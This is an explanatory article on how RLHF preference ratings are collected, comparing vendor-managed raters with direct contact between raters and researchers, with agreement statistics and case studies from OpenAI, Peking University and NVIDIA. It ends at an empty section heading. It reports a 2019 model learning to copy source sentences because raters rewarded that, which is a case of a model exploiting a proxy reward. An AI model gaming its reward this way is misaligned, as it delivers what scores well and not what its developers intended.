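# Direct Contact Between Preference Raters and Alignment Researchers

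## How preference ratings are collected and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of which outputs are better. Developers of language models use it because most people can choose between two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason the method works. Developers pay raters to compare or score model outputs according to written instructions, called guidelines. Many papers call raters labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers. "Researcher" here means a member of the team that designs the task and trains the model on the ratings.

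No set of guidelines covers every case, so raters sometimes have to guess or ask someone. Some projects let them ask the researchers directly. Others send every question through a vendor, a company such as Scale AI or Surge AI that recruits, pays or manages raters for an AI developer. Following a single rating from the rater's screen into the model helps show why this choice might matter.

### From a comparison to a reward model

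In a preference comparison, the rater sees a prompt with two or more outputs and marks the one that best meets the guidelines. Many tools also ask how strong the preference is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, used a nine-point scale of confidence that one summary was better than the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), also from OpenAI, had raters rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

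The researchers use these choices to train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two outputs predicts which one a rater would prefer. If output A scores r(A) and output B scores r(B), the predicted probability that the rater picks A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes its general form as the most widely used model of human feedback. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice.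 If response A leads B by one point, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when the rater picked B. The larger penalty shifts the scores further.

The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters never see most of these outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 labeled samples for the reward model and ran 2 million training episodes against it, so a habit among the raters could affect far more outputs than they had labeled.

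An invented example shows how such a habit can start. A tenant writes on a forum that her ceiling began to leak on 1 March, that today is 29 March, and that her landlord has ignored her for two weeks. She asks whether she may withhold rent. Two summaries of her post are identical except that Summary A repeats "two weeks" and Summary B gives "four weeks", which is what the dates imply. The guidelines require an accurate summary but don't specify whether it should repeat the tenant's figure or correct it to fit her dates, so a careful rater could defend either choice.

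If raters split evenly on cases like this, the reward model learns to score both kinds of summary about the same. If three quarters of them choose B, it learns to score B about 1.1 points higher. If all of them choose B but the researchers wanted A, the data show no sign of a problem, and the finished model corrects people's posts when it should summarize them.

Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries, but their guidelines did not mention copying. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and raters strongly preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The researchers concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers intended, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

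### How a rater can get an answer

A direct channel is any way for a rater to ask a researcher a question and get the answer from that researcher. Projects use several such channels, along with written aids that serve part of the same purpose.

| Channel | Who can ask | Who sees the answer | How fast it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat room | Any rater in the room | Everyone in the room | Minutes if a researcher is online, otherwise hours |
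| Office hours: fixed times when researchers are available live | Any rater who can attend | Those present | At once, but only during a session |
| One-to-one video call | The rater on the call | That rater | At once, after a wait for the appointment |
| Question queue: a list where raters log questions for later | Any rater with access to the list | Usually all raters, in writing | Hours to days |
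| FAQ: a document of past questions and answers | Nobody; researchers or managers compile it | All raters | At once if the case is there, otherwise not at all |
| Comment field in the rating tool | The rater working on that item | Often there is no answer | Researchers may read the comment only after the batch is complete |

A question queue is a direct channel only if researchers write the answers. An FAQ or a comment field alone does not qualify, because neither brings a researcher's reply to a new question, but projects often combine them with a direct channel. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, along with an FAQ and a space on the rating website to record concerns. More recently, *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark in seven African languages, used a similar combination. Its fourteen annotators corrected translated prompts rather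 than comparing outputs, but they faced similar uncertainties, such as how to adapt a prompt that refers to a Western legal system. They could question the research team in a private Slack channel for their language, and the common answers went into an FAQ for that language.

Sharing a researcher's answer with all the raters matters as much as letting them ask questions. Suppose a researcher tells one rater, on a video call, to stick to the tenant's own figure. That rater now chooses A while her colleagues still choose B, so she looks careless when agreement is next measured. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends group communication and a written record of every exchange for this reason. Managers can then keep their answers consistent and trace a shift in the ratings to a change in the guidance.

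Lambert describes a typical vendor contract for preference data as about six weeks of weekly deliveries. If the batches are of equal size and a rater's question takes a week to answer, about a sixth of the data will be rated without the answer, unless someone has the affected items rated again.

### Who employs the rater, and who answers

Raters hired through a vendor can still take their questions directly to the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork, and the OpenAI researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) also recruited its raters on Upwork. The researchers went through the instructions with them in an hour-long phone call, reviewed 20 trial tasks from each rater, and took further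 questions through Upwork's chat feature.

Scale AI has also worked under the opposite arrangement. For Ziegler and colleagues, it used a written description to teach the task to a small group of trusted raters, and it ran the quality checks on everyone else. A developer can also employ raters directly and still place a project manager between them and the researchers.

Pay, hours and hiring depend on the employer, but how raters read the guidelines depends on whoever answers their questions, who is in effect writing new rules. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this by listing their answers on edge cases among the ways their own preferences entered the model. A vendor's manager who tells raters to follow the calendar has the same influence, whether or not the researchers hear of it. We can therefore learn little about direct contact from comparing "vendor" data with "in-house" data unless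 we also know who answered the raters' questions.

### Counting agreement

Researchers usually check whether raters judge as intended by counting how often people choose the same output. Researcher–rater agreement is the share of comparisons on which a researcher and a rater make the same choice. Inter-rater agreement is the same share for two raters, and researcher–researcher agreement is the same share for two researchers. Agreement within each group can be perfect even when the two groups disagree. If every rater picks summary B and every researcher picks summary A, inter-rater and researcher–researcher agreement are both 100% on that item, while researcher–rater agreement is zero.

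Most comparisons go to a single rater because second opinions cost money. Projects therefore set aside some comparisons, called calibration items, to be judged by many raters or by researchers as well. Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their comparisons to five raters each.

Carletta's computational linguistics paper *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* argues that comparing novices with an expert tests how well the instructions convey what the expert thinks they convey, more than it tests the novices. Carletta doubts that subjective tasks have experts at all, and holds that the important measure is how well newcomers do with only the written instructions. Preference training is a partial exception, because the researchers have decided what behavior they want, and their reading is the target even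 if it is no wiser than anyone else's. But once raters can ask researchers questions, researcher–rater agreement reflects the answers as well as the guidelines, so a high figure no longer shows that the guidelines would work by themselves.

Raw percentages also mislead, because people who choose at random still agree some of the time. With two outputs, random choosers agree on half the comparisons. With four they agree on a quarter, since whatever the first person picks, the second has one chance in four of matching it. Chance-corrected agreement removes this head start:

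(p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement one would expect by chance. The top line is the agreement beyond chance and the bottom line is the most that could exist, so random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For an observed agreement of 60%:

- on a four-way choice, (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47
- on a two-way choice, (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

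Two people would have to agree on about 73% of comparisons to reach a score of 0.47 on a two-way choice. The number of options matters here because Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four outputs, while Stiennon and colleagues asked for the better of two.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes more than one way to set c. One version treats all options as equally likely, as in the sums above. A more common one, Cohen's kappa, uses how often each person chose each option. The difference can be large. In Carletta's example, two coders who both use one of two labels 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by luck. In a preference comparison, the two versions should give nearly the same result if the tool shuffles which output appears on the left.

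The correction does not make all tasks comparable, however. If two of four outputs are plainly bad and two raters guess between the other two, they agree half the time and score 0.33 without sharing any view on which is better. The treatment of ties also affects the score. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either party was indifferent, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. Small samples also make the score imprecise. At 60% agreement, 100 comparisons give a standard error of about five percentage points, which the correction doubles to about 0.10 on a two-way choice.

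Researchers cannot resolve all disagreement by answering raters' questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a set of comparisons after three days and picked the same side only 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small (75 comparisons). Participants were asked which answer they would personally like to receive, so the reversals reflect wavering, especially on close calls, rather than a misreading of the question.

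Researchers are inconsistent too, so the rate at which they agree with each other is a useful yardstick for raters. If the researchers who designed a task agree with each other on three comparisons out of four, a rater who agrees with them at that rate is doing about as well as another researcher would. But a rater can agree with researchers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose one summary in each pair is better by the researchers' own standard, and each researcher independently picks it 80% of the time. Two researchers then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a rater who always picks the better summary agrees with each of them on 80%.

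Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations with a trained model as the extra judge. Two noisy annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model, which had learned from both, agreed with them at 0.35. Agreement between the annotators correlated with the model's performance at 0.48 across runs, so low agreement is still a warning. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, human raters also matched researchers slightly more often than researchers matched one another, though the margins of error overlap.

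Agreement between researchers, the benchmark for raters, can also change when the researchers talk to each other. In the same project, it rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Low agreement between researchers can therefore mean that the task is a matter of taste, or only that the team has not yet decided how to handle cases like the tenant's two weeks.

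## The case for leaving contact with raters to a vendor

A developer that wants to talk to its raters has to find them first, which can be a large job. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA built an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. NVIDIA had two vendors find and manage the raters, Scale AI for the general, science and coding parts and the translation company Translated for the multilingual part.

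Researchers can offer only limited contact to this many raters. Suppose each rater has one question a week and a researcher needs five minutes to answer it. Answering them all would take a little over three hours a week for the 40 or so contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' project at OpenAI, but 533 hours for 6,400 raters, or about thirteen people working full time. The true figure would be lower, because many questions would repeat and one posted answer could serve everyone. But each NVIDIA rater supplied only about 20 to 30 ratings on average, so an hour spent teaching one of them would improve few ratings.

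Somebody also has to pay the raters, comply with local employment law and handle complaints. According to Wang and colleagues, both vendors completed an ethical review before the work began and obtained the raters' consent to train models on their work. Scale set pay by project, skill and local cost of living, and ran an anonymous hotline. Translated paid at least the local minimum wage and let raters appeal against bad reviews. A research team that hired directly would have to arrange all this itself, possibly in dozens of countries.

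The wording of these descriptions probably came from Scale, since *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, describes Scale's pay policy and hotline in almost the same words. They are therefore better evidence of what the vendor promises than of what raters experienced. A vendor can also take over an employer's duties and perform them badly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives a different picture of US data work, including complaints about low wages, unpaid training time, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

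Vendors also have an advantage in quality control, because they can spread the cost of identifying reliable raters over several tasks. Finding good raters requires giving many candidates test questions and throwing away the work of those who fail. Ziegler and colleagues noted that on a short project this can easily cost more than the ratings the developer ends up using.

Testing can also replace some of the conversation between researchers and raters. If researchers answer a set of examples themselves, a vendor can hire whoever gives the same answers, and nobody has to explain the reasoning. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, used such a test for a mixed workforce. About 40% of the raters were the project's own researchers and trained specialists, and the rest were outside contractors hired through the company KODA.AI. All of them went through a calibration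 phase, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough moved on to live work.

The vendor's case therefore depends on whether guidelines, examples and tests can carry the researchers' standard to people they never speak to.

### OpenAI and Scale AI in 2019

OpenAI tried something close to pure vendor management in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The researchers' software sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale's software returned the number of the best one. Raters could not ask questions through that format.

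Scale received short written guidelines and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had judged. The guidelines for summarizing Reddit posts fit in a few lines. Under them, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information not in the post. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that the written guidelines for continuing a story in a given style did not completely define the task, because raters also learned from the examples.

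Scale then built its own system for spreading the standard to a larger group of freelancers. Once its few trusted raters had learned the task, they judged many items. Where several of them agreed, Scale kept the item as a benchmark, a test question with a known answer. It mixed these benchmarks into the work of the freelancers, who at first could not tell them from real items. A statistical model continually estimated how far Scale could trust each freelancer, and Scale based how often the freelancer saw a benchmark partly on this estimate. Scale removed freelancers who did poorly. Sometimes it also compared the ratings with a small number of labels from the researchers.

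This took little of the researchers' time, and for simple tasks it seems to have been enough. In one task, raters chose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a novel. With only 5,000 comparisons, OpenAI trained a model whose continuations raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. On a similar task about vivid description, they preferred the trained model's 86% of the time. Scale supplied the raters for these evaluations too, and the researchers warned that such results show the model has learned what the raters like, which may differ from what the researchers care about.

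The system's benchmarks measured whether freelancers agreed with Scale's trusted raters. If the trusted raters had misread the guidelines, the filter would have removed the freelancers who read them correctly.

To check how well the standard had been preserved, two researchers judged 100 items from each of two tasks, and five raters had judged the same items. The table gives the share of items on which two people picked the same one of four outputs, with standard errors.

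| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosers | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that researchers agreed with raters 38% and 46% of the time. Their table lists these figures as agreement between raters, so they probably read the wrong row. The main conclusion holds with either set of figures. Averaged over the two tasks, researchers and raters agreed on 41% or 42% of items, far less often than two researchers did. Using the table's figures, chance-corrected agreement between two researchers is 0.49 for continuations and 0.48 for summaries, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 between a researcher and a rater.

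The mix-up matters more for explaining the poor agreement on summaries. In the table, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if the raters shared a reading of the task that the researchers did not. If the figures in the text are right, that pattern disappears. Even in the table, the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

### Why nobody caught the copying

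The trained model's copying is further evidence that raters and researchers had different ideas of what makes a good summary. After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source text to a human-written summary 89% of the time.

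Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. The copying model's were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. A careful rater might therefore have favored copied text over a model's faulty paraphrase. But accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people, which is why Ziegler and colleagues saw a "mismatch" between their own idea of quality and the raters'.

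The researchers blamed their failure to notice on how they had collected the data. For the summaries they used online collection, meaning that raters judged the outputs of a model still in training and their answers fed straight back into it. Training stopped whenever the ratings fell behind schedule, so Scale had to work fast. By the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's ratings might already have shaped the reward model. The researchers often discovered drops in quality only after a training run had finished.

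Online collection also weakened the benchmarks. They came from the model before training, so freelancers could increasingly tell them from real items as training changed the model. A freelancer could then take care over the benchmarks and rush the rest. The benchmarks would also have contained fewer of the heavily copied summaries that later became the problem.

In another case, raters might have noticed a problem before the researchers did. A coding error reversed the training signal, so the model was trained to produce the text raters were supposed to like least. The guidelines told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They later suggested giving raters a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker on the assembly line stop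 production.

Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect ratings in batches, which would leave time for checks. They also wanted less ambiguous questions, such as asking a rater to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best of four flawed ones. They did not conclude that they should manage raters themselves. OpenAI nevertheless moved to closer contact in its next summarization project. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites the chat room in OpenAI's 2022 project as an example of treating raters as an extension of the researchers' own judgment.

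Slower collection would have helped Scale remove careless raters. It probably would not have exposed the copying by itself, because the trusted raters had the same guidelines and could have had the same habit. To catch the copying, someone who knew what the researchers wanted had to examine the ratings as they arrived.

### Rejected batches and daily meetings at Peking University

A group at Peking University made a test for raters part of its contract with a vendor. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the group collected ratings of a chatbot's answers to provocative questions. Raters judged whether each answer was harmful, then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The vendor, a data company called AIJet, supplied 70 full-time raters chosen from a pool of about 200. Each had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers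 on the test. The researchers paid AIJet more than the market rate so that they could insist on qualified people. Raters earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, compared with a minimum wage in Beijing of $3.55.

Ji and colleagues write that they "did not directly engage with the crowdworkers" and that AIJet took charge of "this process". The passage is about recruitment, so "this process" most likely means finding, testing and hiring raters. According to their account of quality control, AIJet trained the raters, assigned their work and collected their questions, which it discussed with the researchers almost every day in April and May. Contact was indirect because raters dealt with AIJet, but a question could reach a researcher within about a day, which is faster than some question queues that researchers run themselves.

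AIJet's quality team reviewed every item in each batch of ratings, and the researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of what they checked. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before they could reject it.

This rule is strict. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 ratings and the researchers check 100. If they would agree with 70% of the whole batch, it has almost no chance of passing. At 85% agreement, it passes about one time in ten, and at 92% it still fails nearly one time in five because of an unlucky sample.

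The researchers rejected every batch during the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for several face-to-face meetings. Over two months, agreement in the checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The pass mark falls within the latter range, so some later batches may have failed too.

Ji and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a change in what they asked raters to do. At first, raters decided whether an answer was harmful and ranked the answers in a single pass. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether a factual error made an answer harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers decided that their criteria were too simple, so they divided harm into 14 categories, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and asked raters to consider each one. An answer counted as safe only if raters found it harmless in all 14, and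 they ranked the answers in a separate second stage.

The redesign raised agreement in the checks by about 15%, but Ji and colleagues do not specify whether this means percentage points or a proportional increase. Agreement started at 65%, so the redesign would have brought it to 80% on the first reading and about 75% on the second. Something else must have produced the remaining increase of ten points or more. Practice, AIJet's training and the daily discussions are all plausible causes, but the project provides no way to separate their effects.

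Agreement in the checks also measures something different from the researcher–rater agreement in OpenAI's table. If two raters, judging independently, each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no judgments and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree with each other about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Raters in the larger BeaverTails dataset did agree on 82% of the safety labels, but they agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness rankings and 61% of the harmlessness rankings. If the 90% standard applied to rankings too, researchers probably approved any ranking they found defensible, including some they would not have chosen themselves.

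*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) supports this interpretation by calling the same measure an "approval rate". The researchers, also at Peking University, left their vendor unnamed for anonymous peer review, but it was almost certainly AIJet again, since the pay, the entrance test and the 70 raters all match. They considered Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, international platforms where developers can hire freelancers themselves, but chose a local company because they wanted a legal agreement and meetings in person. In their view, hiring a vendor gave them more control over the work.

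Quality control in Dai and colleagues' study involved the raters, the vendor's quality team and the researchers. The vendor's team gathered questions and took them to the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings. The researchers kept the agreement threshold at 90% because the vendor could neither achieve nor afford perfect agreement, and because pursuing it might introduce the researchers' own biases.

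They also ran a comparison that helps explain the earlier improvement. On answers from their first round of training, they asked raters for one overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The approval rate fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Raters agreed with each other 62% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Raters apparently had the same way of reaching the researchers in both cases, so the wording of the question alone may account for a difference of ten points or more. Raters may have had less practice with the combined question, which would exaggerate the effect.

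The Peking University projects are the best published evidence that a vendor can convey a demanding standard to its raters, but they also show that this takes researchers' time. If the 10% rule applied to the entire larger BeaverTails dataset, the researchers checked more than 33,000 safety judgments, in addition to the rankings and the meetings. The vendor saved them the work of recruiting, employing and answering 70 people one by one.

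### How vendors run projects in 2025 and 2026

Commercial projects now commonly work in batches too. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that buyer and vendor first agree on detailed guidelines, which outsiders normally never see. A contract with the typical six weeks of deliveries costs around $500,000. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes the first weeks as calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the data improving its model.

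This schedule gives researchers several chances to correct a misunderstanding, but only if they can use each batch quickly. A team whose training software isn't ready will be slow to learn what to tell the vendor to improve the next batch, and ratings will keep arriving in the meantime. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that is never used in a final model.

The buyer's bargaining power also matters. Vendors have more demand than they can meet, and they favor customers with large budgets or famous names. Developers must book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. When the Peking University team rejected two weeks of work, its vendor asked for meetings. A small developer with a busy vendor may find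 it harder to get that response.

Within a project, several layers of people stand between a rater's answer and the developer. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 200 US raters, Scale gave every annotation at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. NVIDIA's researchers then ran their own checks and removed low-quality work.

For the 2025 dataset, NVIDIA relied more on repeated ratings. Three to five people rated each comparison, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other, or dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. The remaining ratings had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89, using a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Filtering out disagreement raised that figure, which measures only whether raters agreed with each other.

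NVIDIA noticed that raters at one vendor, Scale, tended to call one answer clearly better, while those at another, Translated, more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggested that Scale might train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also considered that the multilingual prompts might be easier and produce more similar answers. Neither explanation fits all of NVIDIA's data. Scale also supplied the raters for the 2024 dataset, whose ratings were as moderate as Translated's, and the coding prompts drew strong judgments even though they came from the same source as the multilingual ones. Scale may have changed its training between projects, in which case a buyer could see the effect in the data without knowing the cause.

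Raters' questions usually go to the vendor's own staff. In the NVIDIA projects, Scale offered round-the-clock support teams and discussion channels with trained moderators, and Translated gave raters a human representative to contact. Neither vendor's list of channels includes a route to NVIDIA's researchers. Scale AI says in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) that it has quadrupled the support team for Outlier, its platform for raters, and added a chatbot that passes harder problems to a person. Raters on Outlier review each other's work, and Scale was piloting a way for them to ask for more explanation of a review. In an undated job advertisement, Scale AI sought someone to draft its messages to raters, ideally a person who had run communities of thousands on platforms such as Slack, Discord or Discourse.

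Newer vendors concentrate on professionals. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor recruit specialists for $100 an hour or more. Much of their work now consists of writing difficult questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, rather than choosing between two answers. Developers can use this material to train models on tasks that software cannot check.

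A former content marketer who uses the name Katya describes two Mercor projects in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the first, she joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions, model answers and grading criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a supervisor later announced in the channel that it was over. The second project involved judging a chatbot's conversations with real users on points such as tone and whether it followed instructions. Mercor scheduled the introductory Zoom session to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

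This is one person's account, but it shows how quickly a vendor can assemble and dismiss a workforce, which is much of what a developer pays for. On the first project, the managers called the developer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was helping to train or what the data was for. She could ask the managers about an unclear case but had no way of knowing which researchers had set the task.

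## The case for direct contact: OpenAI's projects from 2020 to 2022

After the copying problem of 2019, OpenAI's researchers began training raters and answering their questions themselves, though they still hired some of the raters for their next summarization project through Scale AI. Stiennon and colleagues describe this "hands-on relationship" as one of two changes they made to get better ratings. The other was to collect ratings in batches.

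OpenAI's researchers wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and they hired raters to stand in for them because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Their reason for staying close to the raters was that nobody can write down in advance everything they look for in a summary, so the researchers could not just send instructions to a vendor and wait for the data.

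Researchers discover much of what they want by judging cases. Someone drafting guidelines for summaries is unlikely to think of a case like the tenant's until somebody has to choose between two summaries of it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, revised their instructions to raters while working on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, partly because they "developed a better understanding" of what they wanted to measure. At first they asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. This required too much guessing about how someone would use the output, so they asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output gave harmful advice.

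Researchers may also know which qualities they value but be unable to say how much of one they would give up for another. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities for comparing summaries, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no rule for weighing a clear summary with a small error against an accurate but clumsy one. They told the raters, "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website." Guidelines like these are deliberately incomplete, and they work only if the feedback comes from someone who knows how to weigh the qualities.

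### Preparing the raters in 2020

The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. They followed a shorter version of this process for having raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. They scored a small set themselves to find the confusing points, wrote instructions, tested them on a few raters and then opened the task to the rest.

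The accuracy scale shows why the first raters had questions, which went into the FAQ. A summary that contradicted the post, or stated anything missing from it, could score at most 5. A 7 meant the summary had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. Neither rule explained when to give a 6, so the researchers added a note sending confused raters to the FAQ. The tenant's post would cause more trouble, because both summaries contradict part of it and a strict rater would give each a 5 at best.

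The larger group of raters came from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, another labeling company. They started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the reason, a rater has to guess which feature decided the choice. A rater who learns that the researchers chose Summary A because it kept the tenant's own figure can apply the same principle in judging summaries of a post about a car or a job. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

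Before comparing two summaries, raters read them without the original post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations". A rater who has read the tenant's post will understand "landlord ignoring leak, can I withhold?" at once, but someone who sees only the summary may wonder what the tenant wants to withhold. The exercise helped raters notice ambiguities in the summaries.

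The researchers used the shared pool of calibration items for teaching as well as measurement, showing raters the cases on which they had disagreed with one another. The researchers also occasionally judged comparisons themselves to see how often each rater agreed with them. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which the rater's choices matched the researchers' about 80% of the time. They used only choices above that level to decide which reward model was best.

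The researchers also checked whether raters' standards drifted as people gained experience or new people joined. Most batches included the same kind of comparison, between a human-written summary and one from a particular type of model, and the raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

Raters could reach the researchers throughout the project in the chat room, at office hours and on occasional video calls. They also used the chat room to discuss difficult comparisons with each other, so they could get help when no researcher was online. A drawback for measurement is that if two raters talked about a calibration item before judging it, their agreement would partly reflect the conversation.

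All this was practical because the group was small and each person did a lot of work. Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 contractors by name, and their dataset contains 64,832 comparisons of summaries. If those 36 made them all, each made about 1,800 on average. That is many times what each NVIDIA rater supplied in 2025, so the time spent teaching each contractor benefited many more comparisons.

The project was still expensive. It took thousands of hours of raters' time and, in the researchers' words, "significant researcher time to ensure quality". Because of the cost, they did not collect an equivalent set of high-quality human-written summaries, so they could not test whether comparisons were the better use of the money.

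### How closely the raters matched the researchers

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, raters agreed with researchers on 77% (±2) of comparisons between two summaries by the same model, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4). The study's main agreement figures come from these comparisons because the researchers had judged more of them than of any other kind.

The researchers estimated that raters agreed with them 73% (±3) of the time across all the data used to train the reward model. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and the easiest were between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person.

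Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. When several people had rated the same comparison, the researchers tried taking the majority choice of three raters, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one rating per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

A simple calculation gives almost the same numbers. If each rater and researcher independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, any two of them will agree on about 72% of comparisons. A majority of three raters will match a researcher on about 78%, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the model is too simple to prove much. But raters agreed with each other no more often than with the researchers, so the figures show no sign of the shared misreading suspected in 2019. Most of the remaining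 disagreement probably came from close calls and ordinary mistakes.

The researchers' agreement with each other varied even more, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The last figure suggests that conversation can settle cases that written criteria leave open. It is less clear how much discussing one case helps with the next. These researchers had designed the task, written the guidelines and talked through many examples, yet they agreed on only 73% of the pairs in the main comparison. Discussing a pair may mostly help with that pair. To improve thousands of ratings, the researchers have to draw a principle from the discussion that raters can apply to other pairs.

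Higher agreement also did not always produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues fired the lowest-performing raters, but removing the ratings of people with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Removing raters' low-confidence choices made it worse. Careless mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, while discarding a weak rater's work also discards many correct choices. Because misunderstandings shared by all the raters do not cancel out, contact with researchers may be more useful for catching these, such as the preference for copied text, than for making each rater slightly more accurate.

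By judging cases themselves, the researchers also saw where the raters had been right. In 2019, raters had preferred the opening sentences of a text to a human-written summary, which looked like poor judgment. In 2020, raters again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the dataset's human-written summary. The researchers checked this by hand and generally agreed with the raters. The human summaries had been written as bullet points, so they did not read smoothly as a paragraph. Weak human summaries may therefore explain some of the apparent mismatch in 2019. On Reddit posts, the 2020 raters gave poor marks to summaries that simply copied text.

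### Four later projects

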